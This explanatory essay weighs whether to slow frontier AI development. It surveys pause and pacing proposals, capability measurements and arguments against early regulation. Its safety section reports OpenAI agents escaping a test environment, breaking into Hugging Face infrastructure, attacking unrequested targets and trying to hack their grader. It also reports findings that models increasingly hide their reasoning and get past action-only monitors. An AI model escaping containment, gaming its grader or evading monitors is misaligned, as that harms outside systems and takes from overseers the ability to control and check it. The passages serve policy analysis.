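# Whether to slow AI development while the research is young

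## What does slowing AI mean, and what is the dispute?

Slowing AI means deliberately reducing how quickly artificial intelligence systems become more capable. Measures range from a company holding back its next system for a few weeks to a law that forbids certain systems. By late 2026 a bill on the subject was before the US Congress, and the heads of leading AI companies had said publicly that they wanted a slower pace.

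The dispute is about timing as much as danger. Some people argue that restricting AI development would not work, or would do harm if it did, and that governments should leave a young field alone until they understand its dangers. Others answer that a field is easiest to restrain while it is young, because investors, users and rival states do not yet depend on it.

### What there is to slow

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Training is the process that sets them. Computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other material, and later on practice tasks, repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the next attempt. The chips and computing work this takes are called compute. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Training one takes so much compute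 that only a few companies can do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most proposals to slow AI therefore apply to a handful of very large training projects and not to ordinary programmers.

Safety research means making models behave as intended (alignment), understanding how they work inside (interpretability) and testing them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes a slower pace would leave time for all three, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. People who want to slow AI generally want capabilities to grow more slowly while safety research keeps its pace or speeds up.

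### Pausing, pacing and banning

Slowing takes several forms besides a simple delay:

- A pause is a temporary stop to training models more capable than those that already exist.
- Pacing lets development continue, at a rate that depends on evidence that safeguards have kept up.
- A ban forbids a whole class of systems, with no date for its end.

People often mix up the terms. In September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by which he meant that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He wrote that he did not mean halting training or technical progress. The Tribune nonetheless ran an opinion piece that month headlined *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*. A single proposal can also combine a ban with a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill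 in September 2026 that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Pacing can become a pause. Suppose a pacing law requires a company to pass a safety test before it trains a stronger model. A company that keeps failing the test has to stop for an unknown length of time. The difference is that pacing lets development go ahead unless the evidence comes out badly, while a pause stops it until somebody shows good reason to resume. The quality of the evidence therefore matters a great deal. According to Common Dreams, AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that scientists and regulators cannot yet reliably determine a model's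 future dangers. If they are right, a pacing rule has no reliable basis for setting the pace.

Restrictions on development, which govern which models a company may train and how fast, also differ from rules on use, which govern what people may do with a finished model. The United States has long relied on rules on use. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of a long-running expert review at Stanford University, describes how one agency regulates software in medical devices and another regulates drones. Such rules slow frontier AI development only indirectly, by making some products less profitable.

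Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that surviving superintelligent AI requires global limits on development, and that limits on deployment are not enough. The argument for this view is that a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. In 2026, as The Tribune recounts, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A law about what customers do with a product would do little to address an event like that.

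### The infancy premise

Much of the argument over timing starts from the infancy premise, the claim that AI research is at too early a stage for anyone to know its results or its dangers. People have drawn three different conclusions from it.

One conclusion is that it is too early to regulate, because lawmakers cannot write sensible rules for something whose eventual form they cannot foresee, and a rule aimed at the wrong target reduces innovation without protecting anyone. Another is that restraint is easier now, because few people yet depend on the technology and giving some of it up hurts less than it will later. This argument draws its force from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change only before anyone knows its effects. A third is that safety research is too young to keep up, so work on capabilities should wait for it.

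The same premise can support such different advice because each argument adds an assumption that needs its own evidence. Those who say it is too early to regulate assume that waiting will bring the missing knowledge in time to use it. Those who say restraint has little downside assume that governments can target it reasonably well without that knowledge.

The argument from safety research depends on that research lagging behind capabilities, not on AI as a whole being young. It grows stronger as capabilities mature, so evidence that AI has left its infancy would weaken the other two arguments but not this one. Amodei's position in September 2026 fits this argument. He thought AI was advancing drastically faster than before, but as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes, he also conceded that researchers understand only a tiny fraction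 of what happens inside the models.

### Calls for restraint and replies, 2000 to 2025

The dispute predates current AI technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. Joy (2000) considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, but dismissed such options as "undesirable or unachievable or both". The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that a state could do this. He also thought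 the last chance to assert control was approaching fast, since the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had started Joy worrying, replied that October. Joy had called the alternatives to restraint unachievable, but Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and that the sensible course was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

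In 2016, Stanford's AI100 panel, seventeen people from universities, companies and the law, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It expected gradual progress, without sudden jumps in technique. It warned that a fearful society would make missteps that slowed AI or drove it underground, and that safety work would suffer. The panel recommended policies that encourage helpful innovation and build expertise in government, rather than "more" or "stricter" regulation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes with approval the panel's consensus that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much from one use to another.

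The report does support some regulation. Its closing chapter, AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, praises broad legal mandates with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and recommends that governments keep re-evaluating their policies as evidence comes in. Part of the panel's reasoning is also out of date. Its members saw no "general purpose" AI, and each application took years of specialised work, so regulating by application made good sense. That approach makes less sense for a frontier model that writes software, answers medical questions and proves theorems.

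Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, took Joy's side on timing in July 2017. Speaking to the governors of the American states, he called AI the greatest risk facing civilization and asked for swift government intervention, as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. He said AI was a rare case for regulating before the harm, since afterwards would be too late. He wanted regulators to tell developers to make sure a system is safe before going ahead, and otherwise to slow down, which amounts to pacing. Within days, Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* replied that a superintelligent AI might be a danger in the long run, but that this did not justify holding back the merely competent systems of the near future, which could drive cars and diagnose illness.

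That autumn Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, gave the best-known version of the premise that AI is in its infancy. In September, he described AI as still in its infancy in *Intel Invests $1 Billion in the AI Ecosystem to Fuel Adoption*, but he was discussing investment. He addressed regulation at the Web Summit conference, where he said that any kind would be too early, asked what there was to regulate, and said AI was in its "beginning stages", according to Verdict AI's *From the Influencers*. Intel had invested a billion dollars in AI and stood to gain from its growth, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to think it false.

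The first mass appeal for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, Musk among them, wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. They said they were not asking for a general halt to AI development. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei, for one, still thinks a pause at that point made little sense.

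The same institute organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The 2023 letter set a minimum period and covered every model above a known level, whereas the 2025 statement set no period and covered only superintelligence.

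### Amodei's position in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei followed up his September essay with proposals for legislation. Stopping or pausing AI development, wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds:

- Authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.
- AI will bring great benefits.
- It is possible, he believes, to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, it would stop.

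Amodei's opposition to a pause is consistent with his view that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. His proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next generation. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

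Amodei's critics think he concedes too little. Sanders replied that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, and Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts a basic premise, that careful work can make the risks small, without really arguing for it. This seems a fair complaint about the third ground, which matters a lot to the dispute. Someone who doubts that anyone yet knows how to build very powerful AI safely will view its promised benefits, and the advantage of building it first, quite differently.

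The three grounds also have little to do with feasibility. The benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely are reasons not to want a pause, but they have no bearing on whether governments could bring one about. The point about authoritarian states comes closer, but it too describes a bad result, which would follow if democracies stopped and their rivals carried on. That would make a pause infeasible only if nobody could get the rivals to stop as well, or if nobody could check whether they had. Amodei is not wholly pessimistic about this. Infobae reports that in September he suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, compared it to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles, and judged it to be just at the edge of the possible.

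Whether a pause is feasible and whether it is desirable are separate questions that depend on different facts. Feasibility depends on who can train frontier models, whether inspectors can detect a hidden training project, and what companies and states stand to gain by cheating. Desirability depends on how large the risks are, what safety researchers would do with the time, and what patients and workers would lose by waiting. A pause could therefore be desirable but infeasible, or the reverse. If a pause is infeasible today, it makes sense to work on the obstacles, for example by developing better means of inspection, only if the pause would be desirable.

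The questions are connected in one respect, because how desirable a pause is depends on which kind is available. A government may be able to halt companies in its own country within weeks but be unable to halt companies elsewhere. A person can consistently oppose a pause in one country and want a joint one, and Amodei's sentence covers both.

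## Is AI research still in its infancy?

What models can do, what researchers know about making them safe, and how much businesses use them have changed at very different speeds, so AI research has no single age that "infancy" could describe. By December 2026, capabilities were well ahead of both safety research and everyday use.

### What models can do

The best-known measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

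To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, but this is an average over tasks that vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

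In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By January 2026 it was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she thought her forecast was much too conservative, because the next Opus model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

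METR then added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. According to Cotra, they grew a little less than fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025.

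Mathematics changed just as quickly. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says its models' progress in mathematics came suddenly. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only when it moved to a model that was better at predicting text. Pachocki thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research itself. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account but isn't convinced that better text prediction was the cause, since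 so much else was improving at the same time.

All this is hard to reconcile with how people described AI in 2016 and 2017, when the AI100 panel saw no general-purpose AI and expected no sudden jumps, and Krzanich asked what there was to regulate.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's headline figure comes from the kind of work models do best. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and is much easier when a computer can check the answer. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and few penalized mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences, and its November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered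 none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on such tasks too, and METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Evidence from real work is available in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, which covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to their agents. The agents' estimated success rate without help, by the length of time a person would need, was:

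| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, so the length of task agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. They still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

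Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks data like these undermine the famous graphs. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while forecasts based on METR's measure imply tasks more than thirty times as long.

Naam's numbers need some care. In OpenAI's results, agents' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, yet they reach 80% only on very short tasks, so agents must be failing some short tasks for reasons other than length. Success rates fall to 50% at roughly two hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's results. Much of that gap may come from how METR times people, because its testers are new to each task and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over three days of a researcher's job. But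 agents that complete nearly half of a frontier company's two-to-four-hour research tasks are well past the "beginning stages".

### Does AI speed up AI research?

If models help to build better models, capabilities could mature even faster. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Their main public evidence is an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

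Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also have other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as staff, data and compute for experiments, could still be.

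OpenAI's own figures suggest a much smaller effect. Its index of capabilities rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while the research group Epoch AI had measured 14 points a year across the field since late 2024, as TechRadar reports. OpenAI's rate is about a sixth faster, but the two indexes use different tests.

Staff at Anthropic report a far larger effect than either company's test scores show. Those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right and only their work limited progress, it should have sped up much more than twofold. Either the staff overestimate the help, or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limits the pace.

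A METR test from mid-2026 also points to limits. Six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up a training program for a small language model. Volunteers had already made the program more than twenty times faster. The best two models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and METR roughly estimates that people spend $2,500 for each 1%. Those models are no longer the newest, and a program already optimised so heavily is an unusually hard case.

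AI is very likely speeding up AI research, but estimates of the speedup range from slight to about double. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more. Recent gains have depended on huge injections of money and compute that may not continue, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives as one reason to doubt a runaway process.

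### What safety research can establish

The clearest evidence on the state of safety research is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Amodei writes that the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgment, and he runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company.

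The attempt on the grader illustrates a basic weakness of alignment training, in which people or other models score a model's behaviour and the developer adjusts the model to score better. This training makes models helpful and polite most of the time. But a model can score well either because it does what its designers want or because it pursues the score itself, and the difference may appear only when the model finds another way to get the score.

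Researchers could in principle use interpretability to tell the two apart by looking inside the model. They can identify some patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They cannot yet read a model's goals reliably or rule out a dangerous one, which fits Amodei's concession about how little of a model they understand.

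That leaves testing and monitoring. A test can prove that a model is able or inclined to do something harmful. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the testers may have missed the circumstances that trigger the behaviour, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Tests also become outdated. About 14 months after METR introduced the time horizon, its tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models.

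One of the most useful ways to monitor AI models, reading the reasoning many of them write out before they answer, is becoming less effective. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They can also better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In experiments where the institute told models to escape weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. These tests measure what models can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted. Even so, the tools of a young field would normally improve with time, and here better models are making one of them less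 useful.

Companies are putting more people on safety. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the July incident. This figure measures effort, not results. AI may also help less with safety research than with capabilities research, because so much safety work depends on judgment. Designing good tests of AI is part of that work, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' test designs.

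Many of the people building the models share this worry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

### How far AI has spread

AI looks much younger in the wider economy. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of American employees said they use AI at work every day. Only 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

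National productivity growth is unremarkable too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for this kind of gap. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Their main comparison is electricity. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they prefer making society more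 resilient rather than drastically restricting development.

Software, where adoption is furthest along, fits their account quite well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), so writing code was evidently not the only thing holding releases back. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania, who also considers AI a normal technology, prefers market indicators to industry insiders' opinions.

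This argument is strong for the wider economy but weaker for frontier AI companies, which are the first to use their own systems and do not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. The July incident also happened during testing, so slow adoption elsewhere did nothing to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that research has its own bottlenecks, and the gap between a reported 12-fold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress gives them some support.

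### How this changes the three conclusions

AI capabilities are no longer in their infancy, although they remain hard to predict. Safety research is young, and so is the use of AI in most of the economy.

The argument that it is too early to regulate is much less convincing for frontier development, because lawmakers can identify the projects that concern them and have at least one real incident to learn from. It is stronger for rules about uses whose effects have barely appeared. Even there, waiting may not bring clear answers, since METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

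Restraint is easier now for most businesses because they don't yet depend on AI, but AI developers already do. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A slowdown could leave existing agents in place, but it would first affect the people who already rely on AI most and have the most to gain from the next model.

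The argument that capabilities should wait for safety research is the strongest, because the evidence suggests that safety research is far behind. Its main difficulty is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. In his view, extra time for safety research is worth having because capabilities have matured.

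## Why wait before restricting a young technology?

People who want governments to wait can accept that some AI will turn out to be dangerous and still think that lawmakers who act early will mostly restrict the wrong things. The damage from that mistake is hard to see because it consists largely of products that nobody built.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer set out this view at length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, courts, existing laws and ordinary adaptation can deal with most problems as they appear. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, under which nobody should take an action whose consequences are uncertain and potentially dangerous. Reason's 2017 reply to Musk defined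 the principle more dismissively as "Never do anything for the first time."

Thierer makes exceptions for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He and the people who fear superintelligence therefore disagree less about principle than about whether AI poses such harms and how much proof to require before restricting it.

### Finding the right target

A law must define what it restricts, and AI is hard to define. According to National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), a broad definition could cover technologies far outside the law's purpose, and a fixed one may soon be obsolete. Lawmakers may also misunderstand AI. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a body to license AI developers. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn’t meddle*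 (2023) criticizes senators at the hearing for repeatedly comparing AI with social media, although AI applications such as driverless vehicles, diagnostic tools and support chatbots have little in common even with one another.

Frontier development is easier to restrict because so few companies can train frontier models, but lawmakers still have to define where the frontier begins. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. In 2023 the obvious measure was training compute. But OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering, and part of its improvement came from that extra computation, which a limit on training compute would have missed. ChatGPT similarly surprised the EU AI Act's drafters when it appeared partway through their work.

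Mistakes like these matter more because laws last. The National Law Review article points out that once a law exists, the groups that benefit from it defend it, as do the legislators whose reputations depend on it. In his 2023 essay *AI Regulation*, the investor Elad Gil uses nuclear power as a warning. He wrongly wrote that the American regulator had approved no new reactor design since the 1970s. It has certified several, and two reactors of one such design now run in Georgia. American utilities did order almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, but high construction costs and cheap gas are also plausible causes.

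### LeCun's aeroplanes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the best-known comparison for regulating too early. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, the Financial Times paraphrased him as saying that regulating leading-edge AI would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before such aircraft existed. In a May 2024 post that appears in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he wrote about someone in 1925 who urgently wants to "control aircrafts that can transport hundreds of passengers" across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He was answering a call to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and he did not mention regulation. TechSpot sets the comparison in 1930, and a forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, sets it in 1920.

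He makes nearly the same point in each version, that engineers made jets safe through decades of refinement and could not have started before somebody invented the turbojet. The Comet, the first jet airliner, supports him. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of the cabin, and no regulator in 1925 could have written a useful rule about that.

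But governments did regulate the aircraft of the 1920s. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, American officials licensed pilots and certified aeroplanes. LeCun also writes as though nobody had flown the Atlantic non-stop by 1925, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in 1919. His comparison is an argument against detailed rules for machines that don't exist. It doesn't apply to rules for the frontier models of 2026, which people are already using, just as they were already flying the aircraft of the 1920s.

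LeCun would say they are the wrong machines. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that AI models could not plan or really reason. That is hard to maintain now that these systems prove famous conjectures. But Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still considered large language models essentially a dead end and favoured "world models", which predict what will happen after an action. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. If he is right, a law written around language models would not cover the more powerful technology.

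### What experiments reveal

Waiting also lets people find out which fears are justified. Gil noted in 2023 that critics were worried about misinformation, bias, chemical and biological attacks and AI-assisted hacking, though there were hardly any tangible examples of these harms. Two years later, according to the National Law Review article, AI had made false content cheap and quick to spread, but the evidence did not show that it had seriously damaged public information. A 2023 law focused on misinformation would have targeted a problem that was, at least until 2025, smaller than many people feared.

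The danger from hacking, by contrast, proved real, as the Hugging Face incident showed. So experience did separate real dangers from exaggerated ones, but people learned about this one from an actual attack. Supporters of waiting have to show that the harm from such lessons will stay tolerable.

Gil still supported some government action, including export controls on advanced chip technology and a system in which companies report harms and near misses to a regulator, as airlines do. The reporting system fits his argument well, because it speeds up learning and restricts almost nothing. He also thought governments should regulate AI once it posed an actual existential risk, which he expected to happen eventually.

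### Who gains from regulation

Compliance costs are often similar for large and small companies. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but would bankrupt many startups. The Center for Growth and Opportunity article therefore predicts that licences and compulsory testing before release would protect already successful companies and hurt open-source developers, among others.

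LeCun goes further and accuses leading AI companies of wanting regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express applies his theory to the debate over Amodei's proposals. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that the technology investor David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives.

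Amodei does have a lot to gain. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself and thinks the current race between unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he does not conclude that governments should stay away. The opponents of regulation have interests too, since Meta was promoting open-source models when LeCun spoke to the Financial Times.

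The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules and whom they cover. It is a weaker reason to wait, because incumbents usually have more money and influence once an industry has matured. A rule that applies only to the largest training projects would burden few startups, although it might deter a new company from trying to build frontier models.

### What a broad law did to app developers

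The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence on how much a broad law can reduce innovation. It gave people rights over their personal data and limited what companies could do with it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They expected developers to abandon existing apps that earned too little to justify the cost of complying, and to launch fewer new ones.

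Exits rose from about 100,000 apps a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. This sounds worse than it was for users, because the apps that left had only about 3% of the market. The fall in new apps was more serious:

| New apps after the law took effect | Change |
|---|---|
| Number launched | −47.2% |
| Number that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| Number that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
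| Total use, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Total use fell by almost the same proportion as the number of launches, so the missing apps would have been about as popular, on average, as the ones that developers did launch. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would have discouraged mainly the failures, and total use would have fallen much less than launches. Janßen and colleagues used these figures in a model of how people choose between apps and estimated that, in the long run, users would lose 32% of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. This is good support for Thierer's position, since a regulator who can't tell in advance which apps will succeed can't shield those apps from the effects of a restriction.

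It is hard to show that the law caused the exits. Janßen and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR affected developers worldwide. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, offer a different explanation, which is that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about that time. More than 116,000 vanished in a single day, nearly two months before the law applied. The total number of apps in Apple's store barely changed around the time the law took effect.

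These objections weaken the figures on exits more than those on new apps. Launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a clean-up at Google cannot explain. However, they began to fall before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated the law, but launches might also have fallen early because the app market was running out of new ideas. The law probably did discourage new apps, but the drop it caused could be well below 47%.

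The GDPR is also better evidence about broad rules than about early ones. Google's app store was already eight years old when the EU passed the law, which applied to hundreds of thousands of developers with small budgets. A slowdown at the frontier of AI would apply to a handful of rich companies. The estimated loss to users leaves out some of the social value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. The share of new apps that requested sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier decline.

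Rules for a handful of companies can still affect many others. The National Law Review article cites work by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. When those suppliers faced a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits, innovation in implants fell sharply. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical technologies, which makes their result firmer than the app study's. Frontier AI companies are suppliers too, and restricting their next model would delay whatever their customers might build with it.

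### The value of waiting

Option value is what people gain by delaying a hard-to-reverse choice until they know more. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a technology is dangerous, and that restricting it would cost 10 units, whether the government acts now or later. Suppose also that if the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the technology is dangerous.

A government that acts now pays 10 whatever the truth is. A government that waits pays 10 only if the technology proves dangerous, so its average cost is one fifth of 10, or 2. Waiting has saved it 8. In general, let R be the cost of restricting now, p the chance of danger, L the cost of restricting later and H the harm that a dangerous technology does in the meantime. Acting first is better only if

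R < p(L + H), or equivalently L + H > R/p

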